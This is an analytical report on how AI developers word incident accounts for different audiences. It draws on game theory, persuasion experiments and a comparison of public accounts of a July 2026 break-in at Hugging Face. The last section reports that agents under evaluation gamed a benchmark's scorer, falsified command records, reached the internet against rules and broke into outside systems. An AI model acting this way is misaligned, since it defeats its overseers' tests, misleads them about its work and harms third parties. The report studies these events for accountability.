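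In public, calling a serious incident minor would still gain the developer 2 with investors, but it would lose 3 with the official, who would see no need to help. Calling a minor incident serious would gain 1 with the official and lose 3 with investors. Telling the truth therefore leaves the developer better off by 1 when the incident is serious and by 2 when it is minor, so both audiences can believe what it says. This holds even if the developer doesn't value honesty, because it would like to mislead the two audiences in opposite directions.

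The private messages fail because rational listeners ignore them, so nobody is fooled. This can hurt the developer too. If the incident really was minor but investors sell whenever they have no reliable news, the developer misses the gain of 3 it would have had if they had believed it. Such a developer has its own reasons to want a public setting where listeners would believe it.

The developer may still prefer to say nothing. Suppose that, without reliable news, investors assume the incident was minor and the official assumes it was serious. Neither is irrational, since investors may worry more about selling needlessly and the official about missing a real danger. If the developer stays silent after a serious incident, it gets nothing from investors, who guessed wrong, and 3 from the official, who guessed right. That total of 3 is more than the 1 it would get for telling the truth. After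 a minor incident, it gets 3 from investors and nothing from the official, which is again more than the 2 it would get for telling the truth.

Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with a boss who has two candidates for one promotion. If each candidate would stay as long as they had a fair chance of getting it, the boss can keep both by "remaining inscrutable". Farrell and Gibbons expect that a speaker in this position might refuse to speak in public but willingly make meaningless statements in private. A developer that briefs investors and officials separately but publishes no account of its own would fit that description, although it could also be acting this way because it hasn't finished its investigation. The paper leaves open what a listener should infer when a speaker tells them something privately that could have been said in public.

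### The chance that someone compares private versions

Private messages often don't stay private. A simple extension of the example, not in Farrell and Gibbons' paper, adds a chance p that somebody compares the versions and a loss L to the developer if they conflict. The expected loss from conflicting versions is then pL. If the developer gains g when the audience believes a lie, the risk of comparison deters the lie when pL is greater than g.

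With the same illustrative numbers, a developer that tells investors "minor" and the official "serious" gains 2 if the incident was serious and 1 if it was minor. If L is 10, a chance of comparison above 20% deters lying about a serious incident, and a chance above 10% deters lying about a minor one. At 15%, the developer would still understate a serious incident to investors but would not exaggerate a minor one to the official.

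More audiences make comparison more likely. If a developer gives one account to investors and a conflicting one to six other audiences, someone could compare the investors' version with any of the other six. If each comparison has an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. To deter a lie worth 2, the loss from being caught must then exceed about 7.5, compared with 40 if there were only one other audience. In practice, the chances are unlikely to be independent, because one journalist may collect all seven versions or none.

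This deterrent has a large gap because comparing accounts exposes contradictions but not a lie told to both audiences. In the last row of the first table, the developer wants both audiences to think a serious incident was minor, so it can tell them the same lie without contradicting itself. In the mutual discipline case, telling both audiences the same lie would hurt the developer more than it helped. Comparison therefore helps most when the developer is tempted to mislead the two audiences in opposite directions. When it is tempted to mislead both in the same direction, outsiders need independent evidence, such as an affected organisation's server logs.

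The size of L is also uncertain. Experiments in which people discover an inconsistency give some idea of how harshly they react, but a developer may also lose contracts or face lawsuits. Versions can also differ without contradicting each other. In the invented Larkspur accounts, for example, the company could argue that every sentence was true.

Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave reputation out of their model. Other economists have studied speakers who address the same audience repeatedly, and Rahman reviews several of their models. In one by Phillip Stocken, a manager makes unverifiable claims about investment projects, and investors later check them against the company's mandatory financial reports. The manager tells the truth if he cares enough about the future, the reports are informative enough, and investors review his record for long enough. Bénabou and Laroque considered claims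 that later events neither clearly confirm nor refute, and found that a speaker could mislead people repeatedly without losing credibility. Serious AI incidents may be closer to the situation Bénabou and Laroque studied, since they are fairly rare and much of the evidence stays inside the company.

### Combining public and private messages

In a model with two states, the speaker can only reveal everything or nothing. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) allows for a continuous range of states. In the case of an incident, the state could be its severity, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and each audience would choose how strongly to respond. The developer wants the response to equal the severity. An audience's bias is how much more strongly it wants to respond than the developer would like. The developer is tempted to understate the incident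 to an audience with a positive bias, such as nervous investors, and to overstate it to one with a negative bias, such as a reluctant funder.

In the main examples, the developer's loss grows with the square of the gap between an audience's response and the response the developer wants. Private cheap talk conveys nothing to an audience whose bias is at least a quarter of the scale in either direction. In public, the developer behaves as if it faced one audience with the average bias. If the two biases are +½ and −½, private talk is useless, but the average is zero, so the developer can credibly announce the exact severity in public. If they are 0 and +½, the average is ¼ and a public statement conveys nothing, although the developer could credibly tell the unbiased audience the exact severity in private. Public statements therefore work best when the audiences disagree strongly with each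 other but not, on average, with the speaker.

Goltsman and Pavlov also found that a speaker can sometimes do better by combining public and private messages. In one example, the first audience has no bias and the second has a bias of ¼. The developer publicly announces only whether severity is above or below about 0.73, and privately tells the unbiased audience the exact figure only if it is above. The developer's expected loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 in the best purely public arrangement and 0.146 in the best purely private one.

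The public announcement helps because it stops the developer from telling one audience that severity was high and the other that it was low. The silence below 0.73 helps keep that announcement credible, even though the developer and the unbiased audience want exactly the same thing. If that audience always learned the exact figure privately, the public announcement would matter only to the biased audience, which would have no reason to believe it.

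Briefing a friendly audience in full before making a public statement may therefore make that statement less credible, because the speaker then has less to lose with the friendly audience by misleading the public. But Goltsman and Pavlov look for the arrangement that is best for the speaker, so their result doesn't justify delaying a warning to an affected organisation. Once warned, the organisation can also contradict a false public statement, which restores some of the speaker's incentive to be honest.

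A public statement may also be credible only if it is somewhat vague. *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users* (Newman and Sansing, 1993) models a company that knows something about its future value. The company addresses both a shareholder, who needs the information to plan spending, and a potential competitor, who might enter the market if prospects look good. According to Rahman's summary, the company tells the truth if the competitor will enter anyway or could never profit from entering, because a lie would change nothing. Between these extremes, if competition would be very costly, the company reports a range rather than an exact figure. Both listeners know it wants to keep the competitor out, so they would have reason to doubt an exact figure.

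By analogy, a developer that reports "between ten and a hundred" copied records may be giving the most precise answer its audiences could believe without evidence. But this defence only works when readers can't check the number. If an affected organisation has already counted the records, the developer can cite that count, and giving a range instead starts to look evasive.

The audiences in all these models act separately. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) considers audiences who vote together, such as a board or a council. A chairperson proposes a project and needs a certain number of votes. In private, she would send each member whatever message is most likely to win that member's vote, so members learn only that she has proposed it. Public messages are never worse for her than private ones, and they can be better if two members each share some of her interests but conflict with each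 other. The result would apply to an AI developer only if the developer had similar control over a proposal, and it wouldn't settle how to address investors and officials who decide separately.

Some evidence suggests that these mechanisms matter outside theory. In a laboratory experiment, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that adding an audience changed what speakers communicated, and that speakers conveyed more information in games where the theory allowed truthful messages to be credible. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) extends the idea to companies that make unverifiable environmental claims. In its model, some investors want sustainable companies and others care only about money. A sustainability claim attracts the first group but also suggests lower future cash flow, so not every company wants to make it. The paper also reports supporting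 evidence from real companies. Neither paper studies incident reports, where the stakes and audiences are different.

### Limits of the model

The largest practical difficulty is that the audiences must know the developer's motives. In the mutual discipline example, investors believe the public statement because they know the developer would lose 3 by misleading the official about a serious incident. If they thought it would lose only 1, they would expect it to gain more from lying than it lost, and they would ignore the statement even though it was true. Investors must also know that the official is listening, because otherwise the developer's wish for the official's support can't reassure them.

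Nobody can measure these gains precisely, so the direction of each temptation is more useful than an estimate of its size. An analyst can often tell whether a developer would like investors and officials to err in the same direction or in opposite ones. It is much harder to tell which temptation is stronger, and that determines whether the result is mutual discipline or no communication at all.

Farrell and Gibbons also assume that neither audience cares what the other does. But investors care what regulators do after an incident, because a fine or a product ban would affect the share price. A public admission that wins an official's support might reassure investors, while one that prompts an investigation might alarm them more than the incident itself. In either case, the developer's gains from the two audiences can't simply be added together.

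With more than two states, the rule that private honesty implies public honesty can fail. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gave the speaker three possible types and found cases in which private messages could convey information but no public message was credible. The addition argument still holds if the speaker would tell each audience the whole truth. But with three levels of severity, a developer might credibly tell investors only whether an incident was catastrophic, and tell an official only whether it was trivial. Those are different parts of the truth, and there may be no public statement that the developer would make honestly to both.

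Real incident reports often come with some evidence. *Strategic Accounting Disclosure* (Stocken, 2012) separates cheap talk from situations in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie, and from those in which they can lie at a cost. An incident report may involve all three. A developer can prove some facts by publishing logs, leave others out, and describe the model's likely motives in terms that nobody can check. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, falls outside a model in which speakers can mislead only by misreporting the state.

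Evidence can help or hinder public communication. If a speaker can prove good news at no cost and the audience knows the speaker has the information, the audience will treat silence as bad news, so the speaker will usually disclose. Rahman notes that this reasoning fails when the audience doesn't know whether the speaker has any information. After an AI incident, outsiders often can't tell whether the developer withheld a finding or missed it. Goltsman and Pavlov add that when speakers can certify their statements, there can be cases where each audience would learn something in private but neither would learn anything in public. This can't happen in their own model or in Farrell and Gibbons'.

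## Experiments on what tailoring gains and what discovered differences cost

Farrell and Gibbons assume that listeners know what a speaker wants and draw the right conclusions from it. Real readers may do neither, and experiments are the best way to find out how they respond to a message written for them or for somebody else. The experiments below concern health advice, political campaigns, charity appeals and news articles, and most measure whether a message changed people's behaviour or opinions. After an AI incident, an honest developer mainly wants its readers to understand what happened and decide well, so a more persuasive message isn't necessarily a better incident report.

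### Tailored health advice

*Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) combined 57 studies, with 58,454 participants, of printed health advice tailored to readers' demographics, habits or psychology. The average correlation between receiving tailored advice and changing one's behaviour was 0.074, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

A correlation of that size accounts for only about half of one percent of the variation in people's behaviour. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, and the tailored and comparison groups were equally large, it would mean that about 54% of people changed with tailored advice and 46% without it. At that rate, tailoring a leaflet sent to a million people would lead 74,000 more of them to act, while tailoring a notice sent to 30 affected organisations would lead about two more of them to act.

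The effect varied around this average, depending on the behaviour the advice concerned, how many times people received it, how long the researchers waited before measuring the result, and what the tailored advice was compared with. A comparison with no advice tests whether communication helps, so testing whether tailoring helps requires a comparison with a good general leaflet. A smaller review, *How effective is tailored print communication?*, included eight studies that compared tailored material with similar untailored material. In six of them, more people changed their behaviour after reading the tailored version. The review also found that people remembered tailored material better, were more likely to read it, and found it more relevant or credible.

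The effect on credibility is the most relevant to incident reports. Fitting a leaflet to a reader's circumstances can make them trust it more, but the fit isn't evidence that its claims are true. A developer could gain the same trust for a misleading account by tailoring it to its audience.

In health communication, the sender and the reader usually want the same thing. The closest equivalent after an AI incident is a developer's message to an affected organisation, since both normally want to end the intrusion and repair the damage. The developer can tailor this message by naming the server the agent entered and the records it opened, so it seems reasonable to expect some benefit. The health studies are weaker evidence about a letter to investors, whom the developer may want to reassure regardless of what happened.

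### Political advertising

Political experiments come closer to that second case, because campaigns and voters often want different things. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes a large experiment by Tappin and colleagues (2023) on microtargeting, in which a campaign uses personal data to decide which message each voter sees.

In the first phase, more than 23,000 people took part in surveys about two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income. Some received only basic information about the policy, and others also watched one of many video advertisements. The researchers used the results to train a statistical model that predicted which advertisement would work best on each kind of person. In the second phase, more than 5,000 new participants each saw the advertisement that had done best overall, one chosen at random, one the model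 had picked using one to four of their personal characteristics, or no advertisement.

Picking an advertisement by a single characteristic, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advertisement. Using more characteristics didn't increase the benefit. The 70% is a relative gain, so it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. The benefit varied considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

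If this pattern holds for incident reports, a developer would get most of the benefit from one well-chosen distinction, perhaps between readers who need technical details and readers who don't. Consistency would also be easier to maintain, because two versions form only one pair that must agree, while seven form 21. However, the campaign researchers could test their messages on thousands of people first, whereas a developer that needs to warn an affected organisation the same day has to guess what that organisation needs.

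### Messages written by AI

Guesses about an audience matter more now that a communications team can ask a language model for seven versions of a report almost as easily as for one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested an early form of this tailoring in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They collected participants' demographic details and political views and passed them to GPT-4, which wrote a message of about 200 words for each person on the spot. Other participants read a general message, or one that GPT-4 had written for someone with different characteristics. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a control group.

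| Issue | Message for the reader's own profile | General message | Message for a wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the general message did slightly better than the correctly tailored one, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The general message was significantly better on China and NATO. Giving GPT-4 more characteristics, up to nine, made no measurable difference.

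Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may appeal to everyone, in which case tailoring can only replace them with worse ones. GPT-4 may have been inaccurate about what particular groups believe. Or it may have written as if everyone in a group held the group's most common opinion, producing messages that readers found stereotyped. People make that last mistake too. For example, a developer that assumes investors care only about the share price might leave out safety failures that many investors would want to know about.

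GPT-4 is old by 2026 standards, and Hackenburg and Margetts thought later models might do better. Later experiments have had mixed results, as the literature review in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) also concludes. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI messages generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but customised messages were not demonstrably more persuasive than a single general one.

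*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports the clearest result in favour of personalisation. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4 live online. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than in debates between two people, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without personal information, the odds were 22% higher, which could be chance. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the information was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

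Human debaters who received personal information about their opponents were no more persuasive than those who didn't. Their estimated odds of persuading an opponent were 16% lower, though this too could be chance. The result casts some doubt on whether knowing a few facts about an audience helps a writer produce a more convincing account. Still, the debaters had to improvise against strangers, while a company's investor relations staff may have spoken to the same investors for years.

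*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more precise estimate. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models that tried to change their minds. The researchers tested three ways of personalising the conversations, using participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them and, in some versions, their demographic and political details. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment.

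An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. That gain of 2.26 points is about five times the gain from personalisation. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use deep canvassing (a technique campaigners use in doorstep conversations), moved opinion less than the basic instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. However, the researchers randomly assigned strategies, not numbers of claims, so something else about the factual strategy may have contributed.

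This is encouraging for a developer deciding whether to work on wording or on evidence, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Participants apparently responded to factual claims without being able to tell which were true. A long incident report full of times, server names and record counts may likewise convince readers partly because it looks thorough, so someone with access to the logs still needs to check it.

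### Donations in place of opinions

Opinions are easy to change in a survey, so a test with even a little money at stake is useful. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave American participants a bonus of 10 cents and showed each six short posts from six cancer charities. Participants could keep the money or divide it among themselves and the charities. People wrote half of the posts and an OpenAI model wrote the rest. Some posts were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. For example, an older, right-leaning religious man might see a post meant for a young, left-leaning woman who wasn't religious.

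Matching posts had no significant advantage over general ones in the first experiment, with 658 participants, but did in the second, with 642. Matching posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, general posts 11.1%, and mismatched posts 11.0%. The gain from matching was about a quarter of a cent.

A change in the human writers may help explain the difference. In the first experiment, they were students trained in behavioural science who wrote for all sorts of people. In the second, they were members of the public who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. The second group plausibly understood their readers better, but the data don't establish this, because the advantage of matching posts in that experiment didn't differ reliably between human and AI writers.

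An incident report could use the same idea. An engineer at Hugging Face probably knows better than a press officer what an engineer at another affected organisation would want to read first. If a member of the audience helped with the draft, somebody other than the developer would also have a say in which facts matter.

### When the wrong people read the message

Experiments so far suggest that the gains from tailoring are usually modest. The losses depend on who else reads the message. In the first charity experiment, readers rated mismatched AI-written posts as less persuasive than general ones, by about a third of a standard deviation. They did not rate mismatched posts by human writers similarly lower, possibly because the AI tailored its posts more conspicuously, which made the mismatch easier to see. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, a general message moved opinion about twice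 as much on average as one written for the wrong person.

Those readers saw a message that didn't suit them, but readers may react more strongly to a message they think promises something to other people at their expense. Hersh and Schaffner (*When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, 2011) tested this in a survey of 2,500 Americans before the 2010 congressional elections. Each respondent read about a candidate called Williams, described as either a Democrat or a Republican, who had promised to work hard on behalf of the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to vote for him, from 0 to 100.

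The promise to the middle class is the baseline, because most Americans consider themselves part of it. The following table shows how support changed when Williams promised to work for a narrower group instead. The figures are sums of coefficients from Hersh and Schaffner's statistical model, which accounts for respondents' party loyalties.

| Candidate's party and promise | Change among members of the group | Change among everyone else |
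|---|---|---|
| Republican, religious conservatives | +23 | −30 |
| Republican, Latinos | +18 | −22 |
| Republican, unions | −13 | −22 |
| Democrat, religious conservatives | −10 | −36 |
| Democrat, Latinos | 0 | −19 |
| Democrat, unions | +6 | −18 |

Only the first gain is statistically reliable. A Republican who promised to work for religious conservatives gained about 23 points among born-again Christians, whom the researchers used to represent that group. In every case the candidate lost support among people outside the group.

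The first row gives a rough estimate of how far such a message can spread before it backfires. If s is the share of readers outside the group, the average change in support is 23(1 − s) − 30s, which is zero when s is about 0.43. So even the most successful appeal in the experiment would have lost support overall if more than about 43% of its readers had been outsiders. The other five appeals would have gained little or no reliable support even among their intended readers.

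A real gain among Latinos or union members could have gone undetected because each group made up only about 7% of the sample, or roughly 175 people divided among eight versions of the question. The researchers also left out the answers of the roughly one-third of all respondents who said they were not sure. The losses among outsiders are based on far more people.

The later, peer-reviewed article, Hersh and Schaffner's *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), reached much the same conclusion from several survey experiments. It found that voters rarely preferred targeted appeals to general ones, and that the penalty from people outside the targeted group was large enough to erase the gains.

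Hersh and Schaffner suggest that outsiders may have taken the promise as a sign of whose interests the candidate would put first. This matters for incident reports because not every message to one audience implies a disadvantage for another. A developer that tells an affected clinic which server an agent entered is not promising to put the clinic ahead of anyone else. A member of the public who came across the message might find it technical but would have little reason to resent it. A letter assuring investors that the company's next product will be delayed only briefly is closer to Williams' promise, because people worried about safety could reasonably infer that the company puts its release schedule first.

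The results also give campaigns a reason to keep targeted promises secret, since outsiders can't penalise a promise they never see. Hersh and Schaffner cite earlier research by Hillygus and Shields, who found that candidates raised divisive social issues more often in direct mail than in television advertisements. Campaigns apparently chose mail to avoid a penalty. Similarly, a developer might give investors a reassurance on a private call that it would never put in a blog post.

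### Warnings and discovered contradictions

Telling readers about hidden tailoring may not remove its persuasive advantage. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that compared political advertisements matched to people's personalities with unmatched ones, with and without a pop-up warning. People who saw the warnings still found the matched advertisements more persuasive. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites another experiment in which personalised messages kept their advantage after researchers disclosed the personalisation.

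A label such as "prepared for investors" is therefore unlikely to protect investors from a one-sided account. They can learn from it that somebody selected the facts, but not which facts are missing. The letter from the invented company Larkspur could carry this label, and its readers would still not know that an alarm had gone unread for six days.

Readers who find the missing fact elsewhere may hold the omission against the writer, much as the sellers in the paltering experiments did. But those sellers had discovered a deliberate deception, and people who compare two honest accounts might not mind that one is shorter.

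Hersh and Schaffner's survey doesn't show how much being caught in a contradiction hurts a candidate, because each respondent read only one promise and never learned that Williams had told somebody else something different. It shows how much being overheard making a promise to others hurts him. If Williams had promised religious conservatives one thing and unions the opposite, voters who learned of both promises might have doubted even the one they liked. A developer that calls an incident minor in one account and serious in another would face the same problem, and perhaps a worse one, because an incident, unlike a promise, is a matter of fact.

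### How much detail readers want

A single detailed account for everyone would avoid contradictions between versions, but it might have drawbacks of its own. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) studied how the amount of detail in a disclosure affects readers' trust. The disclosures told readers that a news outlet had used AI to produce an article.

The researchers recruited 40 people around a research campus and analysed the answers of 34, excluding six who had failed to notice or read a disclosure. Participants read four articles in each of three sessions. The first session had no disclosures. In the other two, one group saw a one-line disclosure at the top of each article and the other saw a full paragraph. One of the short versions stated that an AI tool had largely generated the article. The matching long version described what the AI had done, added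 that human editors had reviewed the result, and gave an address for reporting errors.

| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Full paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Trust in the outlet (3 to 15) | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Chose to check an article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |

The short disclosure did not measurably reduce trust. The long one reduced trust in lifestyle articles from 9.94 to 9.18 but made no difference to trust in political ones. There were also fewer subscriptions with the long disclosure than with no disclosure, but the difference was significant only for sessions in which AI had written much of the text. Overall, it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

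Yet when the researchers asked which disclosure people preferred, 22 chose the long version and 11 chose the one-line version. The remaining participant thought it should depend on how much AI had contributed. Of the 11 who preferred the one-line version, eight suggested letting readers click for more. Prajod and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between trust and the transparency readers want.

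There are good reasons to treat the finding cautiously. The session without disclosures always came first, so participants may have grown more critical or more tired by the later ones. The long disclosures also revealed more about the use of AI, so their length may not have been the problem. For light editing, the short version mentioned only an extra layer in the editing process, while the long version said that AI had helped to structure the content, refine the language and suggest fact-checks. Readers who learned this may have had good reason to trust the article less.

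The increase in source-checking is also open to interpretation. The researchers had included it as a sign of distrust, but in interviews more participants said they checked because they were curious about the topic than because they doubted the article. For an incident report, more checking would usually be welcome, because a developer whose account is accurate gains when readers compare it with the evidence.

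A more basic difference between incident reports and news disclosures is that people read an incident report to learn about the incident, whereas a note about AI use only tells them how an article was produced. Security teams need the technical details of an incident even if those details lower the public's trust. The participants suggested a short statement with more detail on request, which would serve both security teams and the public as long as the short statement isn't misleading by itself, since many people will never open the details.

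Links to evidence may help too. Prajod and colleagues describe an earlier study in which readers found articles less trustworthy when a label identified them as AI-generated, but the effect was weaker when the article also listed its sources. A developer that admits a failure might similarly lose less trust if it publishes the relevant logs or lets an outside evaluator confirm what they contain. The comparison is loose because a reader can look up a news source but may not be able to interpret a log.

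### Testing incident accounts directly

Advice on communicating AI risk often draws on health and environmental research. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends choosing one main audience for each message and finding out what its members know, worry about and can do. For policymakers with little time, it suggests a short brief with technical appendices. It also recommends testing messages on the intended audience before releasing them.

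The guide treats credibility as partly outside a communicator's control. Its example is an organisation that warns about lung cancer but takes money from a tobacco company. People will doubt its motives however well it writes. An AI developer that reports on its own model has a similar problem, which better tailoring can't remove. Most of the guide's recommendations rest on broad agreement among specialists. Such agreement can reflect shared experience, but it may not show how large an effect is or whether it applies to a new kind of event.

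A direct test would be fairly simple. Half of the participants would read Larkspur's invented public post, from which they would learn that an alarm went off on 4 May but not that nobody read it until 10 May. The other half would read a corrected version that mentioned the delay. Some participants in each half would also see the company's message to the clinic, which gives both dates. Everyone would then answer when Larkspur found out about the break-in, and rate its honesty and its competence separately.

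Among people who read only one post, the comparison would show how much candour lowers perceived competence and raises perceived honesty. Among people who also saw the message to the clinic, it would show how much discovering an omission lowers Larkspur's ratings. If those who read the original post rated Larkspur much less honest than those who read the corrected one did, the difference would help estimate the loss of credibility that deters speakers from giving conflicting accounts.

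A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group of the experiment is 16 divided by the square of the expected effect, measured in standard deviations. Many of the effects in the persuasion experiments are small, and an effect of 0.2 would require 400 people per group, or 1,600 across all four. It is easy to recruit that many members of the public for an online survey. It would be much harder to recruit that many regulators or security staff of affected organisations, who are few and busy, and whose reactions may matter more. Researchers could instead interview small numbers of them and ask which missing facts would have changed what they did.

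## Public accounts of the July 2026 intrusions by OpenAI and Anthropic models

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good case for comparing accounts of an incident because the affected organisation, the developer and outside investigators all published detailed accounts within six weeks. OpenAI, the developer, produced a first post, two dated updates, a conference talk, a technical report and a public summary. The dates in its later accounts show what people inside the company already knew when it wrote the first post.

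### The sequence of accounts

Hugging Face published the first account on 16 July, without knowing who had attacked it. It reported that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its production infrastructure, reached a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Its staff were still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data, and they had informed law enforcement. The post also emphasised that commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack logs, so staff had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face hosts such models, so even the victim had a commercial interest in how it presented the incident. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

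By then OpenAI was close to identifying itself as the source. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to an outside account where agents had stored Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face the next day, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this exchange his favourite detail of OpenAI's 5 August talk at Black Hat, a security conference.

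OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It added seven bullet points on 28 July and two more the next day. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared OpenAI's account unfavorably with the much fuller one Hugging Face had released by then.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR and Redwood Research published the results of their joint investigation in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's technical report was 37 pages long and the outside report 91.

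| | Affected organisation, 16 July | Developer, 21 July | Developer, 26 August | Outside investigators, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Limited internal datasets, several credentials, more than 17,000 recorded events | No count | Commands run on 41 servers, four private code repositories downloaded | About 1,200 agents on a shared message board, about 700 of them in the attack |
| Other organisations | Still checking customers and partners | None | A customer of the cloud company Modal, and an account at an unnamed "Organization 1" | The Modal customer; other targets out of scope |
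| Motive | Unknown | Getting the test's answers | Cheating by finding answers; the summary adds worries about the grader | Mainly learning how the test's scorer worked |
| Earlier warning signs | None mentioned | None mentioned | Signs from May, an alert on 27 June, a compromise found on 5 July | OpenAI's response out of scope |
| Fault | An unknown attacker, using flaws since fixed | Safeguards that had to keep pace with capabilities | Software flaws, misaligned models, weak escalation | No verdict on safeguards; impossible test tasks contributed |

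### Scale and other organisations

To describe the scale, Hugging Face counted the intruder's recorded actions, OpenAI counted the servers on which agents ran commands, and METR counted agents and their more than 70,000 messages. These figures do not contradict each other, but they leave different impressions. Someone who had read only about limited datasets would probably imagine a smaller event than someone who knew that about 700 agents took part.

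Both companies used the word "limited", which describes the data they could confirm as taken better than the access the agents had. By August, OpenAI was reporting that agents had gained full control of at least one production server, collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging platform, and downloaded a private file from a user's account. OpenAI's assurance that the activity had no impact on its own customers' data did not cover Hugging Face's users.

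The list of affected organisations grew with each version. On 21 July OpenAI named only one, Hugging Face. Its update of 28 July added four accounts on four other services, plus a few that agents had accessed during other evaluations. The technical report added that an agent had taken control of a customer's application on Modal and used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact.

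The public list of affected services may still be incomplete. METR left some of OpenAI's search terms out of its report because they mentioned outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident, though a search term doesn't prove that agents entered a service.

### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI wrote in its first post that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions, and that "all evidence" suggested they were fixated on solving the test. Later accounts complicate this explanation considerably.

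The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these for full marks, but they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and many hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. METR concluded that this mattered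 more to them than stealing answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's short version of the findings, called it the most common reason but listed others, including solutions to specific tasks and access to shared infrastructure. OpenAI's first explanation was therefore incomplete rather than simply false.

The difference affects what a reader would do next. A company that thinks its models were trying to get answers might store the answers more securely, while one that thinks they were trying to fool the scorer also has to ask whether it can trust its test results. METR found falsified records of commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7%. All the cases it noticed were small and obvious trials, and the agents' written reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer, not human readers.

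METR's evidence on motive comes mostly from what the agents wrote while working. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents based on that model had also taken part in the attack. METR warned that its AI analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception by the analysts. Still, OpenAI's public summary supports METR's central point about motive. It reports that most agents already had the correct flag and kept going because of what they believed about the grader.

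The best explanation for this change is that OpenAI learned more after its first post. It had connected its models to the break-in only a day before that post, and METR's researchers did not arrive until 29 July. OpenAI's mistake on 21 July was to be too certain. The difference in emphasis between the two documents it released on 26 August is harder to explain. The technical report describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but only the summary mentions that most agents already had the solutions.

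### What OpenAI already knew on 21 July

Readers can also use the technical report to sort the first post's omissions by date. The right-hand column below uses OpenAI's chronology, except in the row on the number of agents, which uses METR's.

| Fact | In the post of 21 July | Known inside OpenAI by then? |
|---|---|---|
| In late May an agent used an unauthorised message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | Absent | Yes, by one internal team |
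| An alert on 27 June led responders to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue | Absent | Yes, by those responders |
| On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | Absent | Yes; OpenAI had opened a security incident and told the software's maker |
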